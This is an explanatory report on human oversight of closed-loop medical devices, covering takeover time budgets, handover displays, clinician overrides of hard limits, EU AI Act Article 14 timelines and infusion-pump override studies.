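A fallback mode keeps treatment going for a while, but then a person has to take over. People may also need to step in when the device has detected no fault. For fallback modes that depend on a human response, FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, access to the necessary programming, and training. A user without enough time, access or training may be unable to override the device, even if authorized to do so.

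### Five forms of control

Approving an action beforehand gives a person the most control over a single decision. The person needs to know the proposed dose, the measurement behind it and anything the device cannot measure, such as the patient's decision to skip a meal. They also need to be able to refuse safely, so the patient must not come to harm while a proposal is pending.

Approval suits a few large decisions a day, such as DBLG2's meal doses, but it would not work for all 288 adjustments that an insulin system makes daily. Even at ten seconds each, approving them would take 48 minutes, and someone would have to wake every five minutes throughout the night. A dose calculated for a glucose reading of 220 mg/dL may also be wrong half an hour later, so an unanswered request should expire.

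Interrupting the device takes less information than taking over, because the person only has to suspect that something is wrong. But they have to know what the stop button does. On a ventilator, for example, it should end the automatic adjustments but keep delivering breaths. Stopping also cannot undo treatment already given. With 2.5 units of insulin on board and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a patient who stops the pump can still expect their glucose to fall by 125 mg/dL and may need to eat.

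A person can also leave the controller running and change its target. This requires knowing the patient and how quickly the treatment responds. *Fully automated life support*, a pilot study in healthy pigs with several treatment loops running at once, argues that automation should give caregivers more time to think about targets and the overall picture. The study did not let people intervene in the therapy, so it could not show whether caregivers would use the time this way.

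Changing the glucose target does little in an emergency. Raising it from 110 to 130 mg/dL reduces the insulin requirement in the example by only 0.4 units. It also does not correct a false sensor reading. If the sensor reads 70 mg/dL too high, the patient's actual glucose would settle at 60 mg/dL with the higher target instead of 40 mg/dL.

At a soft limit, the person has to decide whether the entry is a mistake or a justified exception. They need to know the limit, how far the entry exceeds it and why this patient might need more. A message such as "dose above limit" looks the same whether the dose is 10% too high or ten times too high because of a misplaced decimal point. Displaying the ratio of the dose to the limit would make the decimal error much easier to spot. Correcting the entry should be as easy as confirming it.

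Takeover after a fallback demands the most of the user, who has to run the treatment and may have had no warning. The user needs to know the patient's condition and what the device has been delivering, and must be able to choose and enter a dose. A nurse who can silence the alarm still cannot take over if only a technician has the code for manual settings. FDA recommends that a device in fallback mode not make it harder for a user to take over safely.

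Automation can also weaken the abilities users need to take over. FDA warns of a loss of situational awareness, in which users know less about the state of the patient or the device because automation makes the decisions, and of skill degradation, in which users forget how to make those decisions themselves. An anaesthetist who regularly adjusts the drug by hand is likely to be better prepared to take over than one who has mostly watched a controller do it.

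### The time budget for a takeover

A takeover protects the patient only if the whole response fits into the time before harm occurs:

time until harm > time to detect the fault + notice the alarm + reach the device + understand the situation + act

The time allowed for a person to act has to include the delay before the treatment works. Replacing a blocked insulin tube may take 15 minutes, but the new insulin takes much longer to work.

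FDA gives no response times, so all the times in the table are assumptions to illustrate the calculation. In the slow case, an insulin pump set to deliver 1 unit an hour has a blocked tube overnight, and its alarm sounds once 2 units have failed to get through. In the fast case, a ventilator stops giving breaths to a patient with diseased lungs.

| Step | Blocked insulin pump | Stopped ventilator |
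|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 120 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Notice the alarm | 60 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Reach the device and supplies | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Understand the situation | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Act | 15 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Wait for the treatment to work | 60 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Total response | 270 minutes | 130 seconds |
| Time until serious harm | 360 minutes | 180 seconds |
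| Margin | 90 minutes | 50 seconds |

The insulin user has a comfortable margin under the original assumptions, but a lower basal rate can eliminate it. At 0.5 units an hour, which might suit a child, the pump needs four hours to detect the blockage. The total time rises to 390 minutes, which is half an hour too long, even though the alarm works as designed. An additional alert for rising glucose could warn the user sooner.

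Low glucose leaves much less time. Suppose a patient's glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, so it will reach 55 in 30 minutes. An alarm at 70 would sound only ten minutes before that. If the patient takes five minutes to wake and five to eat, and the carbohydrate takes another 15 to raise glucose, the alarm has to sound at about 93 mg/dL.

A fixed alarm at 93 would wake people on many nights when they were in no danger. DBLG2's predictive request for carbohydrate has the advantage of using predicted glucose, which can distinguish a steady 93 from a rapid fall.

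For the patient on the ventilator, a better fallback achieves more than faster staff could. If the nurse needs 90 seconds to reach the bed instead of 30, the total response time is 190 seconds and the patient suffers harm. But if the ventilator can fall back to breaths at preset settings, the patient might be safe for 15 minutes, and 190 seconds is easily fast enough.

Staff may also have to deal with several alarms at once. Suppose one fault stops two ventilators and a single nurse is responsible for both. The nurse restores the first patient's breathing after 110 seconds, then takes ten seconds to reach the other bed and another 70 to understand the situation, act and wait for the effect. The second patient therefore recovers after 190 seconds. A time budget set for one device can be too short when a network or power fault affects many devices on a ward.

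Average response times are a poor basis for these budgets. If staff take longer than 180 seconds on one occasion in 20, takeover from the stopped ventilator fails 5% of the time, 50 times as often as a technical layer that fails once in 1,000 demands. A manufacturer has to plan for slow responses, including at night and during other emergencies.

The FDA asks manufacturers to verify that users can respond to a fallback and perform the expected tasks. It also recommends using any clinical studies to collect data on what users do when faults occur and fallback modes begin. Times measured in those studies could replace the assumptions in the table.

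### What a safe handover must show

In FDA's example of a handover, a drug-delivery device loses its sensor and switches to a predetermined rate. The device should show the current mode, the reason for the change, the amount of drug delivered, the history of vital signs and how to fix the problem.

The amount of drug delivered can matter more than the last measurement. In the earlier example of internal bleeding, the controller had tripled the vasopressor dose to hold blood pressure at 70 mmHg. If the arterial line then comes loose and the display shows only the last pressure, the patient appears stable. Without the dose history, a doctor might restart the infusion at the original rate, which would cut the dose by two thirds and could make the pressure collapse.

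When automatic control ends, staff need to know why, because the right response depends on the reason. If the arterial line has come loose, they can reconnect it and keep the infusion at its recent rate. If blood pressure kept falling at the maximum dose, the patient needs a different treatment. Staff could not distinguish between such cases from a code like the Therac-25's "Malfunction 54".

Recent vital signs show the person taking over how much time they have to act. A pressure of 70 mmHg that has held steady for an hour is much less urgent than one that has fallen from 85 in the past five minutes. If the device stopped because it suspected sensor drift, the earlier readings may also be wrong, so the display should mark the doubtful period.

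The person also has to take in this information quickly. In the ventilator example, the nurse has 30 seconds to understand what has happened, which is enough time to read a few short lines. A sensible display would first show the patient's current treatment and the action the person needs to take, then the reason for the change. The longer history can open at the press of a button.

Users also need to notice when a mode has changed. If the pump has returned to the basal rate but the patient believes it is still correcting high glucose, the patient may not take a correction dose. FDA calls this kind of mistake mode confusion and recommends that the interface show the current mode and any switch between modes.

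Returning to automatic control requires a handover from the user to the device. FDA recommends entrance criteria, which specify the information the device must have about the patient and the equipment before automatic control begins. When the device prompts the user to report treatment given during manual control, the answer can completely change the next dose.

Suppose a patient injects 3 units of insulin with a pen and turns automatic control back on an hour later, with glucose at 220 mg/dL. With insulin action set to six hours, the two-compartment formula gives about 2.45 units still on board. That is more than the 2.2 units needed to bring glucose down to 110 mg/dL, so the controller should add nothing. If the patient does not enter the injection, the software calculates as if no extra insulin were on board and allows another 2.2 units. Together, the remaining insulin and the new dose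 could lower glucose by more than 230 mg/dL. The controller would stop adding insulin as glucose fell, but it might already have delivered a dangerous amount.

The time of the injection matters as well as the dose. If four hours had passed since the injection instead of one, only about 0.55 units would remain, and the patient would need more insulin. If the patient does not know what they took or when, the device could deliver only the basal rate for the first few hours. This would protect against an unrecorded injection but leave glucose high in patients who had taken nothing.

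The FDA recommends a log of mode switches, user inputs and clinicians' interventions. After an injury, investigators can use the log to work out which doses came from the controller and which from a person.

### Whether a clinician should be able to exceed a hard limit

A hard limit stops the ordinary user, but people disagree about whether a clinician with special authority should be able to exceed it.

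Unusual patients are a good reason to let clinicians override hard limits. Doctors sometimes treat severe poisoning by calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart drug, with glucose and insulin, giving the insulin at 1 unit per kilogram an hour or more. A 70 kg adult then receives at least 70 units an hour, seven times the highest basal rate that AAPS allows for an adult, so a sensible limit for diabetes would block the treatment. The 21% oxygen floor has also had exceptions. Before surgery, some hospitals have given newborns with certain heart defects gas with slightly less oxygen than air, to reduce blood flow to the lungs.

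A limit that blocks necessary treatment can also lead people to bypass every limit at once. A controlled way to exceed that one limit would then be safer than no way to exceed it.

The argument against allowing overrides is that people make more mistakes in emergencies, which is when they are most likely to ask for an exception. Someone who has misplaced a decimal point usually believes the dose is right. As a hypothetical example, suppose clinicians try to exceed a limit 1,000 times, 900 times by mistake and 100 times for a good reason. If a warning stops nine out of ten mistakes, 90 wrong doses still go through along with the 100 right ones. When most attempts are mistakes, even attentive clinicians can let through almost as many wrong doses as right ones.

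How much harm a hard limit can do depends on whether the patient can get the treatment another way. If a doctor can give the drug with a syringe or a second pump within a minute, a hard limit on the closed-loop device does little harm. If the device is the only route, as with an implanted stimulator, a limit that is too low may leave the patient without effective treatment.

It is safer to let clinicians exceed the hard limit only in manual mode than to let them raise it for the automatic controller. If a clinician doubles the cap on extra insulin and the sensor later reads too high, the controller can deliver twice the overdose. A clinician who gives a single manual dose above the limit can judge that dose and watch its effect. The drawback of requiring manual mode is that some of the sickest patients lose automatic control.

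A second person's confirmation can catch mistakes if they check independently. If each of two people misses one wrong dose in ten, both should miss only one in 100. But if the second person agrees without checking half the time, both will miss 5.5 in 100, or 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The second person should therefore calculate the dose from the patient's weight and the prescription before seeing the colleague's figure.

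Confirmation also takes time, and there is almost none when a ventilator stops. A patient at home at night may have nobody to ask for confirmation. The method suits planned treatment with unusually high doses better than emergencies.

A time-limited release raises the limit for one patient for a set period. If the maximum insulin rate rises from 10 to 20 units an hour, a 30-minute release allows at most 5 extra units. If the release didn't expire and someone forgot to restore the limit overnight, the patient could receive 80 extra units in eight hours. The raised rate still needs an upper limit, since a misplaced decimal point is just as possible during those 30 minutes.

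The end of the release can be dangerous too. If a patient depends on a high vasopressor dose and the rate drops automatically after 30 minutes, blood pressure may collapse. For such drugs, the device should warn staff well before the release ends. It should then continue the current rate and block any increase until someone decides. If staff keep renewing the release, the limit is probably wrong for that patient and needs review.

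### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which are subject to the Act's strictest duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider of a medical device is normally its manufacturer. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, such as a hospital, to carry out.

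As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

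The requirement for a safe state is particularly important for closed-loop devices, because a ventilator that stopped giving breaths would not be in one. Reversing an output, however, is often impossible once the device has delivered it.

Article 14 requires providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require evidence that the bias has become less frequent. It also sets no response times and does not list what a device must show when a person takes over. FDA's nonbinding recommendations are more detailed on both handovers and users' ability to respond.

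The right to override does not clearly conflict with a hard limit. Article 14 allows a person to reject the system's output, which a clinician can do by switching to manual treatment. It does not require the device to deliver whatever dose the clinician chooses. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, not for medical devices.

The article fits hospitals better than homes. It assumes that a deployer receives the system and that someone is assigned to oversee it. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a patient using an insulin pump at home is not a deployer. The manufacturer must still design the product for oversight, but there may be no organisation to train the patient or arrange for someone else to oversee the pump while they sleep.

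Some closed-loop devices may fall outside Article 14, because the Act covers AI systems and many controllers use fixed rules or conventional equations. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the trade association MedTech Europe, in its response to a consultation on high-risk classification, warned of legal uncertainty over devices that combine rule-based and AI functions. This uncertainty could apply to an insulin system with a predictive controller and a learned component that adjusts its settings.

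### When Article 14 begins to apply to medical devices

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed it. The Omnibus attributes the new timetable to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also give 2 August 2028 as the date for the final stage of implementation.

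Patients may receive devices that do not meet Article 14 long after its requirements take effect. A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a better handover display would make it safer.

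The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit particular requirements, including those of Article 14, where medical device law already provides equal or better protection. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

A separate reform of medical device law could go much further. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the Commission has proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to products in Section B, so any oversight requirements would have to come from medical device law.

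Lawmakers had already rejected such a move once. During the Omnibus negotiations, European Parliament committees considered amendments to put medical devices in Section B. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The agreement of 7 May 2026 kept medical devices under the Act's high-risk rules. MedTech Europe (2026) was disappointed because it wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through medical device law rather than under two parallel sets of rules.

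Two sets of rules can make manufacturers document the same safeguard twice without improving it. But removing one set is harmless only if the other contains equivalent duties. When the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, it also required the Commission to write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A similar duty for medical devices, with the same deadline, would answer much of Health Action International's objection.

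The dispute continued after the Omnibus took effect. In September, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned against removing medical devices from the AI Act, as *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports. Health commissioner Olivér Várhelyi defended the plan to put all AI rules for devices into medical device law and called for quick negotiations, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*.

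On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and medical device law. The committee also asks the Commission to propose tailored rules for AI-based devices and wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The date for medical devices remains 2 August 2028 unless the negotiations change it, because the committee's position is not law.

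## What hospitals learned from fixed and overridable limits on infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps have left a large record of how people treat hard and soft limits, which closed-loop devices have not yet done. These pumps contain no AI and take no measurements from the patient. A nurse programs the dose, and the pump compares it with limits that the hospital has stored. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, by an expert panel, treats AI in such pumps as a future possibility.

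The pumps log each warning and what the nurse did next. Researchers have analysed these logs for millions of infusions to measure how often the limits stop mistakes and how often people override or bypass them.

### The drug library

A smart pump is an infusion pump that checks doses. For each drug, its library stores standard concentrations, dosing units and up to four limits: a soft and a hard minimum, and a soft and a hard maximum. Hospitals often keep a separate profile for each type of ward, because a sedative dose that is normal in intensive care could stop a patient's breathing on an ordinary ward. Some pumps also warn when a nurse changes the rate by more than a set percentage in one step.

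*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) describes how Cincinnati Children's Hospital set its pump limits. Doctors, pharmacists and nurse practitioners built a library of 158 medications for newborns, and staff updated it four or five times a year. Only 60% of the entries had a hard maximum, and for the rest the pump could at most warn about an overdose.

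Nurses can also program a pump without the library, in what manufacturers call basic mode, by entering only a flow rate in millilitres an hour. The pump then has no record of which drug is in the syringe, so it cannot apply a dose limit. Hospitals track "library compliance", the share of infusions that nurses program with the library; the remainder is the bypass rate.

### A tenfold error in a fentanyl infusion

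Fentanyl is a strong opioid that can stop a patient's breathing. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022) gives the doses and limits for a neonatal unit in Helsinki, which can be used to trace how a pump would respond to one mistake.

A baby weighing 1 kg needs fentanyl at 1 microgram per kilogram per hour. The syringe holds 5 micrograms per millilitre, so the correct rate is 0.2 mL per hour. The nurse misplaces the decimal point and enters 2.0 mL per hour, which would deliver 10 micrograms per hour.

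The pump displays a warning because the rate exceeds the library's soft maximum of 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour. The nurse can correct the rate or confirm it. If the nurse confirms it, the baby receives ten times the prescribed dose.

If the hospital also sets a hard limit at 5 micrograms per kilogram an hour, the pump won't start at a higher rate, and the nurse has to enter a different rate or cancel. The Helsinki team set only soft limits because intensive care sometimes requires more than the usual maximum. The same concern is behind the argument over whether clinicians should be able to exceed a hard limit.

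In basic mode, 2.0 mL an hour is an ordinary flow rate, and the pump starts without a warning. If nobody checks for four hours, the baby receives 40 micrograms instead of 4.

A wrong weight can defeat the soft and hard limits together, which is a common-cause failure. On a pump that calculates the flow rate from the dose and the weight, one extra keystroke that enters 10 kg instead of 1 kg also produces 2.0 mL an hour. The display still shows the prescribed dose of 1 microgram per kilogram an hour, which is well within both limits.

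### Hard and soft limits compared

Evidence that smart pumps reduce errors overall is mixed. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020), in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, describe an Australian study in which the error rate fell from 8.1% to 3.9% after the pumps arrived, and another in which 67% of infusions had at least one discrepancy despite smart pumps. The results are clearer for hard limits alone.

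In an experiment on a simulated ward, Trbovich, Pinkney and colleagues measured how often nurses corrected various errors when using three types of pump: a traditional pump, a smart pump, and a smart pump with a barcode reader.

| Type of error | Traditional pump | Smart pump | Smart pump with barcode reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose beyond a hard limit | 38% | 75% | 79% |
| Wrong patient | 46% | 58% | 88% |

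For doses that exceeded only a soft limit, the type of pump made no difference. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology on nurse medication administration performance* (2011) concludes that smart pumps may reduce errors when hospitals add barcodes or use only hard limits. Even with a hard limit, nurses failed to correct about a quarter of the excessive doses. Some nurses may have programmed the pump without the drug library.

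Nurses in a simulated ward know they are being watched, which can exaggerate or hide problems. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) used real records instead. Five American hospitals in one network added hard maximums for vasopressors, and the study compared 19,377 entries from before the change with 46,303 from after it.

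The share of entries that triggered an alert fell from 4.7% to 4.0%, while the share of alerts that the team counted as effective rose from 23.0% to 37.3%. Per 1,000 entries, effective alerts rose from about 11 to 15, and ineffective ones fell from about 36 to 25. Some of this improvement is probably automatic, because nurses cannot override a hard limit.

The size of the excess doses is more informative. Doses above the soft limit exceeded it by an average of 188% before the change and 95% afterwards. With a soft limit of 20 micrograms a minute, the average excessive dose would have dropped from about 58 micrograms a minute to 39. The hard limits seem to have removed the most extreme doses, although the study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old limits.

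### How often nurses override and bypass limits

Melton and colleagues analysed the Cincinnati neonatal unit's records from 2014 to 2016, which covered 370,305 starts of continuous drug infusions. Nurses used the drug library for 87% of them, and 4.3% of starts triggered an alert.

The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some by as much as 29 times. The causes included misplaced decimal points and confusion between two drugs running at the same time. Nurses entered doses above a soft maximum 10,168 times. They overrode the warning in 79% of cases and cancelled or reprogrammed the infusion in the other 2,093.

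The team examined 20 of the hard stops individually and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other five were probably deliberate attempts to fill the tubing quickly. Filling it took an hour at the prescribed rate, so nurses programmed two to four times the dose to finish in 15 to 30 minutes.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest recent figures, covering 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses used the drug library for about 96% of infusions and overrode 96.4% of the warnings they could override. All seven researchers work for the pump manufacturer Baxter. The institutions had enrolled in a programme to analyse their pumps' performance, so their compliance may be higher than usual.

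Souza and colleagues count one "good catch" for every 34.5 infusions programmed with the library. The rate of prevented errors may be lower, because 68% of these catches are hard-limit alerts. The count does not show whether the original dose was wrong, and a nurse who meets a hard limit can abandon the library and start again in basic mode.

Compliance was much lower in five intensive care units in Bogotá. Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, report that staff used the drug library for 66% of 35,738 infusions in 2023, the first year the hospital monitored its pumps this way. The pumps recorded 9,995 overrides and 5,589 hard-limit blocks.

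*The impact of drug error reduction software on preventing harmful adverse drug events in England* (Sutherland, Gerrard and colleagues) analysed a year of records from two National Health Service trusts, collected between January 2016 and April 2017. The pump manufacturer BD funded the work. Of 1,493,035 infusions, 42% ran without the drug library. After the team excluded chemotherapy, simple fluids, blood products and intravenous nutrition, 745,170 infusions remained, and 55% of those ran without it. Staff therefore skipped the library more often for the ordinary drugs it was meant to check than for the excluded infusions.

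### What the blocked doses might have done

Sutherland and colleagues also tried to estimate how much harm the hard limits had prevented. The pumps in the two trusts had blocked 6,067 doses above a hard maximum. The team set aside 4,652 because they were less than twice the limit and, judging by a sample, came from rounding, small discrepancies or reasonable increases. Twelve pharmacists, in three groups of four, then scored the remaining 1,415 from 0 (no harm) to 10 (probable death).

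The pharmacists' average scores classed 747 of these events as little or no harm and 668 as moderate or severe harm. The 668 included 110 that could have caused permanent disability or death. Potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if it runs too fast, accounted for 28% of the 668.

The paper's method cannot establish its conclusion that the software prevented severe harm or death in 110 patients. The pharmacists knew the drug, the type of ward, the dose and the limit, but nothing about the patient. They also assumed that the infusion would run until the next expected check, though a nurse might have noticed the mistake within a minute.

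The paper's rate of potentially harmful events is probably too low. It divides the 668 events by all 745,170 infusions, which gives 0.9 per 1,000. But a pump in basic mode cannot record a hard-limit event, so the events should be divided by the 338,263 infusions that used the library, which gives about 2 per 1,000. If nurses made the same mistakes as often without the library, about 800 potentially harmful doses went unchecked that year, including about 130 that were potentially severe. The real number could be lower if nurses mainly bypassed the library for safer drugs, or higher if they bypassed it when they were in a hurry.

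Direct observation suggests less serious harm. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, Lyons, Furniss and colleagues compared 2,008 running infusions in 16 English trusts with the doctors' orders. They found errors in 11.5% and potentially harmful errors in 1.1%, but judged none likely to prolong a hospital stay or cause lasting harm.

These results are compatible with the pharmacists' ratings. At the rate in the two trusts, 2,008 infusions would include, on average, fewer than one potentially severe error, so an observational study of that size can easily miss the rare, very large mistakes that hard limits are best at stopping.

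### Careless users or badly set limits

How often nurses override warnings depends mostly on how many of the warnings concern real errors, which the logs do not record. A 96% override rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a hospital has a problem with its nurses.

Souza and colleagues reported that nurses overrode 96.4% of warnings, which means they changed or cancelled 36 infusions for every 1,000 warnings. If only those 36 doses were wrong, the nurses caught every error, and the limits produced 964 useless warnings. If 200 doses were wrong, the nurses missed 164 of them. The override rate is the same in both cases, but the hospital needs better limits in the first and better responses to warnings in the second.

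Poorly chosen limits can eventually make users careless by causing alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing too many that require no action. A nurse who has correctly overridden the same warning 30 times may override the next one without reading it.

Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by looking at how far the doses exceed the limit. In Cincinnati, morphine often triggered alerts at only 20% above the soft limit, which suggests that the limit was too low. In Bogotá, the hard maximum for noradrenaline was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram a minute, and the blocked doses ranged from 0.9 to 280. A dose of 0.9 could well be a deliberate increase for a very sick patient, but 280 is 350 times the limit and almost certainly a typing error.

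Alerts were also unevenly distributed across patients. One patient in Cincinnati triggered 827 alerts for two sedating and pain-relieving drugs in a single month, about 5% of all the alerts that the unit recorded in three years. Repeated alerts came mostly from patients who needed much more than the usual dose, often at the end of life. The nurses were probably right to override these alerts, but a real error would also have been easiest to miss in these patients.

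A change in the override rate while the limits stay the same suggests that users are responding to alerts differently. Nurses at a Cincinnati hospital overrode 71.4% of all alerts in 2014 and 76.4% in 2016, and the hospital made no major change to its limits in that period. Melton and colleagues suggest that nurses may have become less sensitive to the alerts, but add that the change is small. A few patients with hundreds of justified overrides could also have raised the rate.

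Comparing hospitals shows how much depends on the limits. The rates of hard-limit events below are calculated from the published totals.

| Study | Infusions programmed with the library | Hard-limit events per 1,000 of these infusions |
|---|---|---|
| Melton and colleagues, newborns | 87% | 0.5 |
| Sutherland and colleagues, two English trusts | 45% | 18 |
| Souza and colleagues, 90 institutions | 96% | 22 |
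| Narváez-Martínez and colleagues, intensive care | 66% | 237 |

The studies count slightly different things. For example, the rates for Cincinnati and England include only upper limits, and one infusion can produce several events. But much of the nearly 500-fold difference between units must come from where each hospital sets its limits and which drugs it gives, because nurses in one unit are very unlikely to make dangerous mistakes that much more often than nurses in another.

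In the Bogotá data, pumps blocked 735 doses of midazolam, a sedative, but recorded only 17 overrides of its soft limit. For noradrenaline, they recorded 648 overrides and 270 blocks. The hard maximum for midazolam, 15 mg an hour, may therefore be tight enough to block doses that staff regularly want to use, although one attempt at 200 mg an hour shows that the unit needs some limit.

An investigator cannot tell from the logs alone whether an override was a mistake, because they contain the dose the nurse entered but not the one the doctor intended. The investigator has to compare the entry with the prescription or ask the staff. When Melton and colleagues asked nurses about basic mode, which bypasses the pump's drug library, they learned that the library lacked many of the intravenous fluids in use on the unit. More training would not have solved that problem. The hospital began adding fluids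 to the library. Hospitals can make such reviews a routine use of override logs.

### Errors within the normal range

Kuitunen and colleagues tested their limits before the Helsinki unit started using them. They began with 601 reports of medication errors from 2018 and 2019, 21 of which concerned a wrong infusion rate. Six of these involved a misplaced decimal point, and in two cases staff had mixed up the rates of two drugs.

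The team set each soft maximum at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which leaves room for rounding. They then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, using four drugs that had appeared in the error reports.

| Rate entered | Test cases | Cases that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 | 0 |
| Ten times too high | 32 | 32 (100%) |
| Five times too high | 32 | 26 (81%) |
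| Twice too high | 32 | 12 (38%) |
| Rate meant for another drug | 98 | 24 (24%) |

The limits caught every tenfold error without producing a single false warning. They missed many of the smaller errors because a limit has to allow the highest dose that any patient normally needs. A limit triggers a warning only when

size of the error > soft maximum / prescribed dose

The soft maximum for dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, is 16.5 micrograms per kilogram a minute. For a baby prescribed 10 micrograms, the pump warns of any dose above 1.65 times the intended one. For a baby prescribed 2 micrograms, it warns only above 8.25 times the intended dose, so a fivefold overdose triggers no warning. The limit therefore gives the least protection to patients on the lowest doses.

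A lower maximum would catch more errors but produce false warnings for babies who need the higher dose. The test measured only whether the pump displayed a warning. Nurses override most soft limits in practice, so a warning in the test does not mean the error would have been prevented.

### Linking the pump to the prescription

A pump can detect a wrong dose that is within the normal range if it can compare the dose with the prescription. Some hospitals therefore link their pumps to patients' electronic records. The record sends the drug, dose and rate to the pump, and the nurse checks them before starting the infusion.

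*The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations* (Skog, Rafie and colleagues, 2022) covers three hospitals in San Diego before and after they introduced such a link. BD also funded this study. In this point-prevalence study, observers went through the wards and compared the infusions running at that moment with the orders. They checked 350 infusions in 2017 and 367 in 2018, about a year after the change.

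Errors in giving the drugs fell from 41.1 to 32.4 per 100 infusions, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.12). Errors with high-risk drugs, such as insulin and opioids, fell from 12.8 to 6.8 per 100, which is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Other changes in the hospitals may have contributed, since infusions of expired drugs also became rarer and the link does nothing to prevent those.

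After the change, nurses still programmed 111 of the 367 infusions by hand. The observers found nine wrong doses or rates among these, compared with seven among the 256 infusions that used the link. The nurses did not choose at random which infusions to program by hand, so the difference may be partly because those cases were harder. The link also introduced opportunities for other mistakes. Seven of the ten errors in selecting a library entry occurred in infusions that used it.

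The link hardly affected whether nurses bypassed the pump or its library. The observers recorded 20 cases before the change and 17 after it, and all 17 involved infusions that nurses had programmed by hand. A nurse who programs an infusion manually in basic mode avoids both the link and the library.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, covers such problems in a safety alert, *Sentinel Event Alert 63*. The alert gives the example of a busy health-care worker who enters a wrong flow rate outside the drug library and seriously injures the patient. It also cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the smart pump or its library made up about 10% of all errors and policy violations with infusions. That share understates the danger, because a bypass removes every dose limit, while many of the other violations in such studies are missing labels.

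Pump design can make nurses less likely to bypass the drug library. Hall and colleagues cite a recommendation that pumps open in the library by default, so that a nurse has to choose deliberately to leave it. Hospitals also need to keep checking that staff use the system. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes a large health system in the American Midwest that gave this job to a dedicated nurse.

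### What carries over to automatic controllers

A general cap on insulin has the same weakness as the dopamine limit. Limits also catch very large doses more reliably than plausible ones. If a glucose sensor reads 70 mg/dL too high, the resulting dose would be quite normal for another patient, so a limit may miss it, just as it may miss a twofold programming error.

Records show that nurses bypassed the drug library when it lacked the fluid they needed. Similarly, people with diabetes enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten when the controller gives them too little insulin. This is only an analogy, and the hospital pump studies cannot show how often patients do this at home.

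Alert fatigue does not affect a controller, which applies a hard limit to the last of its 288 daily commands exactly as it did to the first. Alert fatigue can still affect the person the device notifies. A controller that stays at its limit for eight hours overnight issues 96 commands in that time, and a user who received a separate alert for each would soon learn to ignore them.

A controller can also hit a limit continuously, which nurses rarely do. The neonatal unit in Cincinnati recorded 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum in three years. A controller with a faulty sensor could make nearly that many in half a day. Checking each entry can catch a typing error, but a controller also needs a limit on the total dose.

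When a smart pump blocks a dose, the infusion does not start, and the nurse has to recheck the entry. The errors that hospitals count as prevented therefore result from both the limit and the nurse's second look. A closed-loop controller that reaches a hard limit usually continues at the maximum permitted dose, and nobody reconsiders whether that dose is right. The same limit is therefore likely to prevent less harm in a closed-loop device than in a pump programmed by a nurse, unless reaching it also prompts human review or a sensor check.

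## Why people who supervise automation miss its errors

A nurse rechecks a dose after a pump blocks it, but the supervisor of a closed-loop device has to notice, often without a prompt, when a treatment that nearly always runs well has gone wrong. The FDA describes this as a change from active to passive use and warns that people may trust the automation so much that they fail to recognise when they need to step in.

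Nobody has good figures for how often people supervising closed-loop devices miss their errors. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks modelled on aircraft cockpits and from studies of AI that only advises doctors.

### Four problems with different causes

The FDA asks manufacturers to plan for automation bias, complacency, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation. An anaesthetist could have any one of these problems alone or several together.

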